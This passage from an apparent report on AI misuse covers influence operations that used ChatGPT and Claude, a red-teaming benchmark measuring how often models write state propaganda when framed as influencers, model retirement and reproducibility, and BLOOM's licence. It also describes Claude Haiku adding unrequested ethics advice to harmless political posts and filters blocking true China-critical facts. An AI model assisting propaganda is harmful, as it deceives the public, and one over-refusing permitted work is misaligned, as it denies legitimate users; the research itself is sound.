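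A company called STOIC ran the Israeli operation. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts were linked to the company. OpenAI's ban took away a writing tool, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed the accounts that carried the text to readers.

Later reports covered more kinds of abuse. OpenAI's June 2025 report, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described ten cases, including a job scam that probably came from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines and deceptive employment schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described the fraud cases of February 2026, in which criminals used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and to hide that they were not native speakers.

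The reports contain only scattered evidence of what happens after a refusal or a ban, and it is not encouraging. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), it announced that it had banned more accounts from the same operation, which was now producing content aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. The operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools, and they seem to have had ChatGPT write the instructions for those tools, so OpenAI's ban could have removed at most one step in their production.

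A refusal had equally little effect in October 2025, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help with a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*, which summarises OpenAI's February 2026 report, says that ChatGPT refused. The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and the user later had it polish a report on the campaign.

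OpenAI has rated many of the operations it found on the Breakout Scale. The ratings for those discussed here rise sharply in 2026.

| Reported | Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | Posts and comments | None above 2 |
| June 2026 | "Tech and Tariffs", China | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
| June 2026 | "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Short comments and images | 2, by Nimmo's definitions |
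| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Lower end of 3 |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", Iran | Polishing articles and writing to editors | 4 for the articles, 2 for comments |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", Russia | Internal reports | 5 |

Neither Chinese operation of June 2026 found an audience. "Tech and Tariffs" criticised American trade policy, and its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. Most of its posts on X got little or no visible response. The other operation posted complaints about data centres on several platforms, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. This matches the definition of Category 2.

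In the more elaborate August case, the International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles checked on the institute's website had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts that promoted the site and for German posts on a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), but not to write any of the site's articles. The posts usually got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

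### Dark Clark and the Iranian bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that reached further. The company named the Russian one Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", an invented person who supposedly led the Social Research Center, a think tank in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre presented itself as a platform for research on the region's Indian diaspora. It employed local people who apparently did the research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians.

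The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Because these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the centre rather than merely watching it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). The centre's employees produced most of its published work themselves.

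In a smaller part of the work, the operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it.

Dark Clark was rated Category 5 for a different trick. Its operators reported emailing schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news site took up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters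 from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

This was the first time OpenAI had disrupted an operation at that level. Yet the rating is little evidence of how dangerous text generators are. The operation's effect came mostly from a fake email address and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, both available to propagandists long before ChatGPT. The evidence of its success also comes partly from operators who wanted to impress their superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

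The Iranian operation made more use of the model's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and used it to write to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists in Middle East Monitor, a British site, according to NPR. Another outlet was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can post without staff review, so placing an article there is much less of an achievement than getting one past an editor.

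OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. The same operators used the same model to generate batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed and which OpenAI rated Category 2. The articles spread further because real outlets published them. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years and has seen that those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

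Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been more than a shortcut for the Iranians. It let them produce English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thought would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier. This is some of the better evidence that a text generator helped an influence operation do something new. It also suggests that denying the operators access to a good model could have hindered them, at least if they had no comparable model.

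OpenAI banned them too late to prevent most of this. The earliest article it found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The fake journalists had therefore been in print for about fifteen months when the company announced its ban. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency page showed that the account was based in Iran, which an editor could have checked in a minute or two without help from an AI company.

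### What a company can learn from its own logs

Threat reports are good evidence of abusers' methods. OpenAI could read the Russian operators' memos about staff and wages, which a researcher who saw only their posts would probably never have found. Linvill thought that using ChatGPT as a shortcut had helped get them caught. The Burke Institute investigation started with generated social media posts and uncovered the whole fake institution. In both cases monitoring probably mattered more than refusals, because it exposed work that people had done without the model.

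The reports are much weaker evidence of how much misuse there is. They cover only the operations that OpenAI detected and chose to publish, so thirty operations is a minimum, and those that went undetected may be different. Careful operators may spread their work across several models or avoid hosted ones altogether. OpenAI has reported that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models run on local machines. The rise from Category 2 to Category 5 might mean that AI-assisted propaganda has become more effective, but it might equally mean that OpenAI has become better at finding ambitious operations, or that one forged email succeeded by chance.

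The reports also don't measure the effect of a ban. That would require knowing how much an operation published before and after losing its accounts, and what happened to a similar operation that kept them. Without such a comparison, the best guess depends on what the operators used the model for. Dark Clark's operators used it to write up their reports, which they could easily do themselves. The Iranian operators used it to edit their English, which is a greater loss, though other models can do that too.

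OpenAI also has an interest in the impression these reports give. It chooses the cases, assigns most of the ratings and holds the underlying conversations. The conflict of interest was clearest in June 2026, when OpenAI, which needs many data centres, reported that foreign agents were criticising data centres. To its credit, it said that the public's concerns were real and that the operation had not visibly shifted opinion. But readers still could not see how it had chosen this case over others it could have published.

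Outsiders can check what an operation makes public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that the Burke Institute's website listed at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Journalists found the Iranian articles and asked the outlets about them. These checks support OpenAI's account of what the operations published, but not its account of who was using ChatGPT or how much the model helped.

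Other companies' reports have similar limits. Anthropic's 2025 report describes an influence-for-hire business that used Claude to write comments and to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The business reached tens of thousands of genuine accounts in many countries and languages, according to Security Boulevard. This changed the method more than anything in the Dark Clark case, since the model made decisions that a human manager would otherwise have made.

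Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which Anthropic describes as the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm someone did with AI than they would have done without it, in speed, scale and depth. This is closer to measuring marginal risk than a Breakout category is, but Anthropic has to estimate what would have happened without the model because it cannot observe that in its logs.

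Google's security researchers published a comparable report on its Gemini models in January 2025. They found that influence operations used Gemini for research, translation and drafting, and that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of this use. They saw Gemini making the operations more productive more than giving them new abilities. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its two October 2026 cases, writing that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

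Even if OpenAI had perfect records of how people use ChatGPT, it would not know how the text affects readers. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats it as an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

### Testing what models refuse

Refusals are easier to study from outside than bans, since anyone with API access can send the same request to many models. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from 8 providers in July 2026 to measure how often each would write a social media post promoting a claim from a real Russian, Chinese or Iranian campaign.

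Their system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to the three states. A language model extracts specific claims and scores each from 1 to 10 for how much harm it would do if it were false and widely believed. A second model checks the claims against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The researchers keep the harmful claims, exclude those found to be true from the scores, and sample 50 new claims each week.

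Each claim goes to each model in four prompts. The simplest just asks for a social media post, while more manipulative ones cast the model as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None mentions disinformation or where the claim came from. Another language model then judges whether the answer made the claim worse ("amplified"), repeated it as it was ("preserved"), removed most of the harm ("attenuated") or left it out. The two bad outcomes are added together:

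compliance = share of answers that amplified or preserved the claim

integrity = 100% − compliance

Integrity ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge agreed with human raters on 92.3% of answers in a validation test, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Model size did not explain it either. Mistral's three models each complied with more than 87% of requests, and they often invented details. One added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original claim.

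OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time. It never amplified a claim, but it toned down 35.4% of the claims and repeated 44.5%. Across the models, the plain request got the highest compliance, so a propagandist would often have gained nothing by inventing a cover story.

A model could score well by refusing to write about politics. To check for this, Quelle and colleagues ran the test with 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, and 50 well-founded criticisms of China, including one about the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows the share of each kind of claim that seven of the models passed on.

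| Model | Harmful claims | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

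Some of Haiku's apparent safety comes from general caution. It often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics to posts about harmless facts, and the judge counted these posts as toned down. But general caution cannot account for most of its score. If Haiku had treated harmful claims like harmless ones, it would have passed along about 70% of them, but it passed along 9%. The Ministral models barely distinguished between the two.

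Haiku's caution also makes it less useful to some legitimate users. A teacher or campaigner who wants a short post about NATO, or a researcher who needs a large set of political messages for an experiment, is more likely to get it from GPT-5.6 Sol than from Haiku. But Sol will also write a propagandist's post more often. A company that hosts its model can accept this tradeoff more easily than one that gives away the weights, because it may still catch propagandists by monitoring their accounts.

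Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were less willing to write about facts critical of China than about harmless facts, by 64 and 78 points respectively. For Kimi, the provider's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. The mechanism that can stop propaganda can also suppress true statements that a government dislikes, and a good overall score does not distinguish the two.

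*InfoOps Bench* tests only one part of hosted access. The researchers sent their requests through an API and did not test whether a company would later have noticed the pattern and closed the account. The results may therefore understate the protection around a hosted model. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model such as Llama 4 Maverick, so the results may overstate its protection. The prompts were all in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. The study also measured whether models would write the posts, not whether anyone would have believed them.

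### Persuasion and the Preparedness Framework

Until April 2025, OpenAI also had a policy of not releasing a model that was too persuasive. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each model's risk in these areas as low, medium, high or critical, and committed not to deploy a model that still rated high after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o low in every area except persuasion, where the model narrowly reached medium. In February 2025 it kept the model behind its Deep Research tool out of the API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion.

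Under the 2025 version, this treatment applies only to dangers that are, among other things, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It handles persuasion through its usage rules, investigators, and guidelines for model behavior.

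There is a reasonable case for the change. Propaganda usually works slowly, and a laboratory test of persuasiveness would have given little warning of Dark Clark, which depended on forged identities and unwitting employees. Most of the operations OpenAI caught failed because nobody saw their posts, which a more persuasive model would not have fixed.

The case is weaker for operations that do find readers. Quelle and colleagues cite experiments in which further training and better prompts raised the persuasiveness of AI models by more than 50% across hundreds of political issues. Such a model could be very useful to someone who already has a dozen outlets willing to print their articles. Under the old framework, OpenAI had to measure this ability before release and could have held the model back. Its investigators now have to find the operators after release, and by the time they found the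 Iranian ones, almost 100 articles were already in circulation.

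## Codex: research on a model that only its maker holds

A company that hosts a model can close an abuser's account, but it can also withdraw the model from everyone. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access three days later to Codex, a version of GPT-3 that specialised in writing computer code. Codex had been available since 2021 as a free, limited trial, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, grew out of it. Users could not keep a copy because they had never had the weights.

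Withdrawing Codex did nothing to prevent misuse, since OpenAI told the same users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model that could also write code. The harm to research was a side effect of an ordinary product decision. It is still a drawback of hosted access, because researchers could have kept using a downloaded model.

### Three days' notice

According to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, 96 papers on the preprint server arXiv had mentioned Codex in their abstracts since August 2021. The count misses papers that appeared elsewhere or were still in draft, and may include a few that discussed Codex without using it.

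Some people used Codex for ordinary language as well as code. A Twitter user, jkronand (2023), was writing a tutorial on prompting techniques that raise a model's score on school mathematics problems by rewording the question. The papers in the tutorial had used code-davinci-002, the best-known Codex model. To compare two wordings fairly, researchers must test both on the same model, and this one would be unavailable in three days. AI Snake Oil added that if an old result can't be reproduced on a newer model, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong.

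Some replies to jkronand were unsympathetic. One said that academics should have used open-source tools, and another said that companies can support a product only for so long. Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI spokesperson, pointed out that Codex had been a free, limited trial from the start. That is a fair response to customers, but it does not help anyone who wants to check a published paper.

OpenAI partly reversed its decision within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes a Twitter post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We didn't realize how much people liked this model". Researchers could apply for continued access through a form. The company did not explain who counted as a researcher or how long access would last.

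The reprieve won by the protest lasted about nine months. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a brief failure on 2 June, so the company was still running the model then. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that in July the company scheduled the model to shut down on 4 January 2024. Microsoft, which also hosted the model, let existing customers use it until 14 June 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. The protest therefore gave people time to finish their papers but left others little time to check them.

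### What hosting takes from research

Researchers cannot reliably repeat an experiment without a fixed version of the model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Only 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of these were fit to rerun, and none fully reproduced the original results. One had relied mostly on code-davinci-002, so most of it could not be repeated. Another had reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time, but in 15 new runs the success rate never rose above 56%. The original paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so it is hard to know whether the model had changed.

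The lack of usable code or data was a bigger obstacle than hosting, however, and affected 50 of the 85 papers. Among the 18 better ones, six had problems with missing files and five with retired models. Open weights would have helped only with the retired models. But authors can still find missing files, while they depend on OpenAI to bring back a retired model.

The problem is common in medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 uses of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of cases, the company had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

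The share is higher now because in October 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date of 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, which accounted for 1,318 of the uses. Wolfrath and colleagues had treated it as having no retirement date. The versions to be retired include the one they used to extract model names from the abstracts.

If researchers cannot inspect a model's training data, they cannot check whether it included the questions on a medical exam, so the model's score is unreliable evidence of skill. They can write new questions, but a company that trains on its users' requests may then add those to its training data, making the test unreliable for later models. Most open-weight models present the same problem, because their makers keep the training data private.

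A model's internal states are the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word. To find out which parts of a model lead it to invent a source, a researcher can record these numbers, change some of them and see whether the behaviour changes. A researcher with only hosted access cannot do this kind of study, however many answers they collect.

Researchers who want to study how further training changes a model need permission to train it. OpenAI has long sold fine-tuning, but it stopped accepting new customers for the service in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. An outside group that wanted to repeat Middlebury's experiment of fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing would then need open weights or another company's service. Unlike the withdrawal of Codex, this restriction may prevent some misuse, because fine-tuning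 can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

### Which conclusions a closed model can support

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a researcher wants to conclude. It defines a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text, with everything in between hidden, and identifies three problems with using one.

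The *versioning problem* is that the model may change or disappear. For example, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% on a test of recognising prime numbers.

The *credit assignment problem* is the difficulty of telling whether a chatbot's behavior comes from its language model or from another part of the system. The chatbot may add hidden instructions to the user's request, search the web, use a calculator or filter the answer. If it does well at arithmetic, the calculator may be the reason. The provider's filter on Kimi K3 caused the same problem in the refusal tests of July 2026.

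The *information restriction problem* is that the text of an answer often lacks what the researcher needs. The table shows how these problems affect different goals.

| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check separately | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only after solving the versioning problem | Yes |
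| Compare models | Only after solving versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only after solving all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes; the study may also need training data or code |

One of their examples shows why text alone can be too little. Marissa has gone camping without her pillow, so as a substitute she fills an old sweater with something. A researcher wants to know whether a model's predictions fit the physical world. Leaves would be an unusual filling but would work, while water would not. Neither is likely to be the model's first choice, so the researcher needs to compare the probabilities it gives to the two words:

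score = log P(leaves | story) − log P(water | story)

A positive score means that the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". In an invented example, one model gives "clothes" a probability of 30%, "leaves" 0.2% and "water" 0.001%. A second model also gives "clothes" 30%, but swaps the other two probabilities. The first model's score is about 5.3 and the second's about −5.3, yet both would usually complete the story in the same way. A researcher with the weights can calculate the scores directly, but one with only the text would have to request the completion many times, because a word with a probability of 0.001% appears about once in 100,000 answers.

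Asking the chatbot whether leaves or water makes more sense would test something else, though it would cost much less. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that such questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so a closed model could look better than it is. The chatbot could also state a probability in words, but that number may not match the one it computes.

A company can host a model and still share these probabilities. The APIs for the original GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 provided them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that still provides them for words the user chooses.

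They conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating, comparing or explaining language models, and want reviewers to be able to reject papers that ignore these problems. According to Willison's *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, the researcher Anna Rogers proposed a milder rule, that nobody should have to compare a new system with one that is not open and reasonably reproducible. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for computational linguistics, now tells reviewers not to ask for such comparisons. This rule seems easier to defend than routine rejection, since a closed model may be the only one that can do a given task.

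### Which models scientists use

Scientists have been moving towards open-weight models, though not necessarily for the sake of openness. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Software then removed false matches (such as "falcon" meaning the bird), papers that only mentioned a model, and statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

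About 40% of these papers used a single family of models, such as GPT or Llama. These single-family papers are the best evidence of which models researchers prefer, because a paper that compares many models will include some that its authors would not otherwise choose. GPT's share of them fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families had reached 44.0% by then, and half of that was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%, and France's Mistral had 0.8%.

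Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no apparent link to China. The figures for other open-weight models were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin argues that if openness were the attraction, Chinese institutions would also use more of the open models made elsewhere.

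That does not quite follow, because a researcher who wanted an open model and thought Qwen was the best one would have no reason to choose Llama. The comparison also leaves out most of the papers behind the trend, because the first or last author's country was known for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. But Dunivin's broader point, that price, performance and language may explain the shift as well as any commitment to openness, is plausible, and the study does not claim to establish the researchers' motives.

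Dunivin also warns against equating open weights with open science. Open weights can make a study repeatable, but they don't give anyone a reason to repeat it. A scientist who downloads Qwen can keep, run and alter it, but usually cannot see what Alibaba trained it on. A few models, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, come with their training data, code and intermediate versions, which lets researchers study how an ability develops during training.

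Biomedical researchers appear to rely more on hosted models. Wolfrath and colleagues found that 77.7% of uses were of commercial models and 12.2% were of open-weight ones. The two studies counted differently, so the exact gap between their figures means little, but many of the papers at risk are in a field where people may act on the results.

### Proposed repairs

OpenAI responded to the Codex protest with a researcher access programme, the easiest remedy for a company to offer. Such a programme can waive fees or keep an old model running for a while, but the company chooses who benefits. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal for research in general. Under structured access, approved outsiders could do more with a model while its weights stay on the company's servers.

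*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators see only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as word probabilities. White-box access includes all internal states and the ability to fine-tune. A company could offer much of this access through an API without handing over the weights. This is technically feasible, since two public services, America's National Deep Inference Fabric and its European counterpart, already give researchers remote access to the internal states of open-weight models.

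Companies have been slow to offer deeper access to their own models. Some let outside evaluators test models before release, but usually with only black-box access and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Deeper access carries real risks, because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator could misuse a version that does not refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage such risks with contracts, limited accounts and audit trails. Even then, this access would serve a few groups looking for dangerous abilities and do little for other researchers, such as linguists studying grammar.

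Companies have made more progress on how long models stay available. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, compared with the three days it gave for Codex, and its June 2023 version of GPT-4 stayed in the API for more than three years. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch, though it can withdraw a model sooner for security or compliance reasons.

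These promises have limits. In October 2026 OpenAI gave API customers only three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Earlier that year, it had given ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice for GPT-4o, which it had already withdrawn once and restored after complaints. Notice is also more useful to a company that needs to move its software to a new model than to a scientist who needs the old one. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most university groups probably couldn't afford it.

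OpenAI could give researchers longer access to an old model without giving up any control over misuse. It could keep the model on its own servers, monitor the accounts that used it and close them if necessary. The main obstacle is the cost of keeping rarely used models running, so preventing misuse does not justify this loss to science.

Researchers also want legal protection for testing models in good faith. Someone who measures how readily a chatbot writes propaganda has to ask it for propaganda, which may look like abuse to the company's monitors. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that leading companies' terms prohibit such research, so anyone who does it risks a ban or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor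 for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* adds that some researchers avoid the work because they fear losing their accounts or a future job at the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a safe harbor should protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, but only if they disclose problems responsibly. Companies could promise this by contract without waiting for a law. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects businesses with people who find security flaws, published a standard version that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it builds on earlier protections for security research, including a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The framework protects researchers only where a company accepts it. It gives them no new access to a model's data or internal states, so it covers only research they can already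 do.

### When outputs are enough

Many studies do not need any of this. If a chatbot produces a new mathematical proof, a mathematician can check the proof without the chatbot. One well-documented conversation is enough to show that a chatbot can give a user dangerous medical advice. Michaelov and colleagues accept both kinds of study, as well as research on how people respond to the systems they use. A psychologist studying how ChatGPT affects its users would learn less from a fully open model that hardly anyone talks to.

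Open weights don't guarantee identical results either. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes et al., 2025) notes that even a model running on a researcher's own machine can give different answers with the same settings. Researchers can deal with ordinary variation by running a test many times, which also works on a hosted model for as long as the company keeps it available.

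A study of a hosted model can also work like an opinion poll, which remains useful even though nobody can repeat it with the same people on the same day. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which found that some of the hosted models in its own experiments had been retired, recommends dating every measurement and treating the raw answers as the main record. This approach suits the July 2026 test of propaganda requests well, because a person worried about misuse needs to know what the models would write that month. If the researchers keep the answers, others can judge them by different standards after the models are retired. But they could not try a new prompt on a retired model or find out why it had toned down a harmless fact.

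## BLOOM and LLaMA: sharing weights under conditions

Researchers who have a model's weights do not depend on its maker the way Codex users did. In 2022 and 2023, two developers tried to give scientists this independence while limiting misuse. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, let anyone download its model BLOOM but forbade certain uses. Meta shared its model LLaMA only with researchers it approved.

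### BLOOM's licence

In July 2022, BigScience released BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. More than 30 working groups had built it in public, partly because its creators disliked how few companies could make such models. They also worried about misuse, so they wrote their own "Responsible AI License", or RAIL, for the weights instead of using Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits any use.

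The BigScience RAIL License (2022) lists 13 forbidden uses. Several of them concern the misuse of text:

- generating or spreading "verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others";
- generating or spreading text without stating that a machine wrote it;
- impersonating, defaming or harassing people;
- breaking any law, which would include fraud.

Other items ban medical advice and uses in law enforcement or asylum decisions.

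BLOOM's disinformation clause misses much propaganda because it covers only verifiably false claims. The Chinese accounts that complained about electricity prices in 2026, for example, mostly expressed opinions. If they had used BLOOM, they would still have broken its rules on labelling and impersonation, so those rules probably cover more propaganda than the disinformation clause does.

The labelling rule also affects honest users. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where yjernite invited comments on BigScience's behalf, one user raised a serious concern about the rule. Read literally, it would forbid a survey like Cornell's, in which readers judged GPT-2's articles without knowing where they came from. The list of forbidden uses has no exception for research.

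Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a modified version of it, must write the same restrictions into their own terms and give recipients a copy of the licence. These requirements also apply to a company that hosts the model for customers. BigScience counts a different model trained to imitate BLOOM's answers as a modified version.

BigScience had few means of enforcing the conditions in BLOOM's licence. It reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and told users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But BigScience receives no information from a copy on somebody's own computer, so it is hard to see how this would work. The licence sets no penalties either. BigScience would have to discover a violation, identify the person responsible and go to court.

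By 2025, some model makers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025).

A website that distributes models can act against one without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, removed a model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Hugging Face staff said that the model served political purposes, which the licence of an underlying component did not allow. The licence therefore had an effect, but the removal would not reassure people worried about free expression. It also did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

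### Can anyone license weights?

A copyright licence lets people copy something that the owner could otherwise stop them from copying. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable, so there may be nothing to license. American copyright protects expression, whereas weights are numbers that a computer calculates during training. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) also treats weights as functional and places them outside copyright's rules on derivative works.

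A developer could rely on contract law instead. Henderson and Lemley think federal copyright law may override contract claims, and that American laws against computer misuse and bypassing copy protection would help little. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, which is a problem when a file is passed from person to person.

Henderson and Lemley see advantages in this legal weakness. They think private terms discourage good-faith research and limit competition, and that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid. Leaving that decision to legislators seems right for fraud, which is illegal whichever model the fraudster uses, but it would leave a gap for propaganda, much of which breaks no law.

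### What happens to the terms when models change hands

Licences like BLOOM's spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that their share on Hugging Face rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, helped by the image generator Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that by May 2025 it had fallen to 12.1% of models with a stated licence. The number of models with these licences had nearly doubled since January 2024, to about 79,000, but open-source licences had grown faster.

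McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking whether people obey these licences "severely lacking". Software can detect that a project uses a restricted model, but not what the project uses it for. Researchers have therefore studied an easier question, whether people who modify a model and publish the result keep the restrictions.

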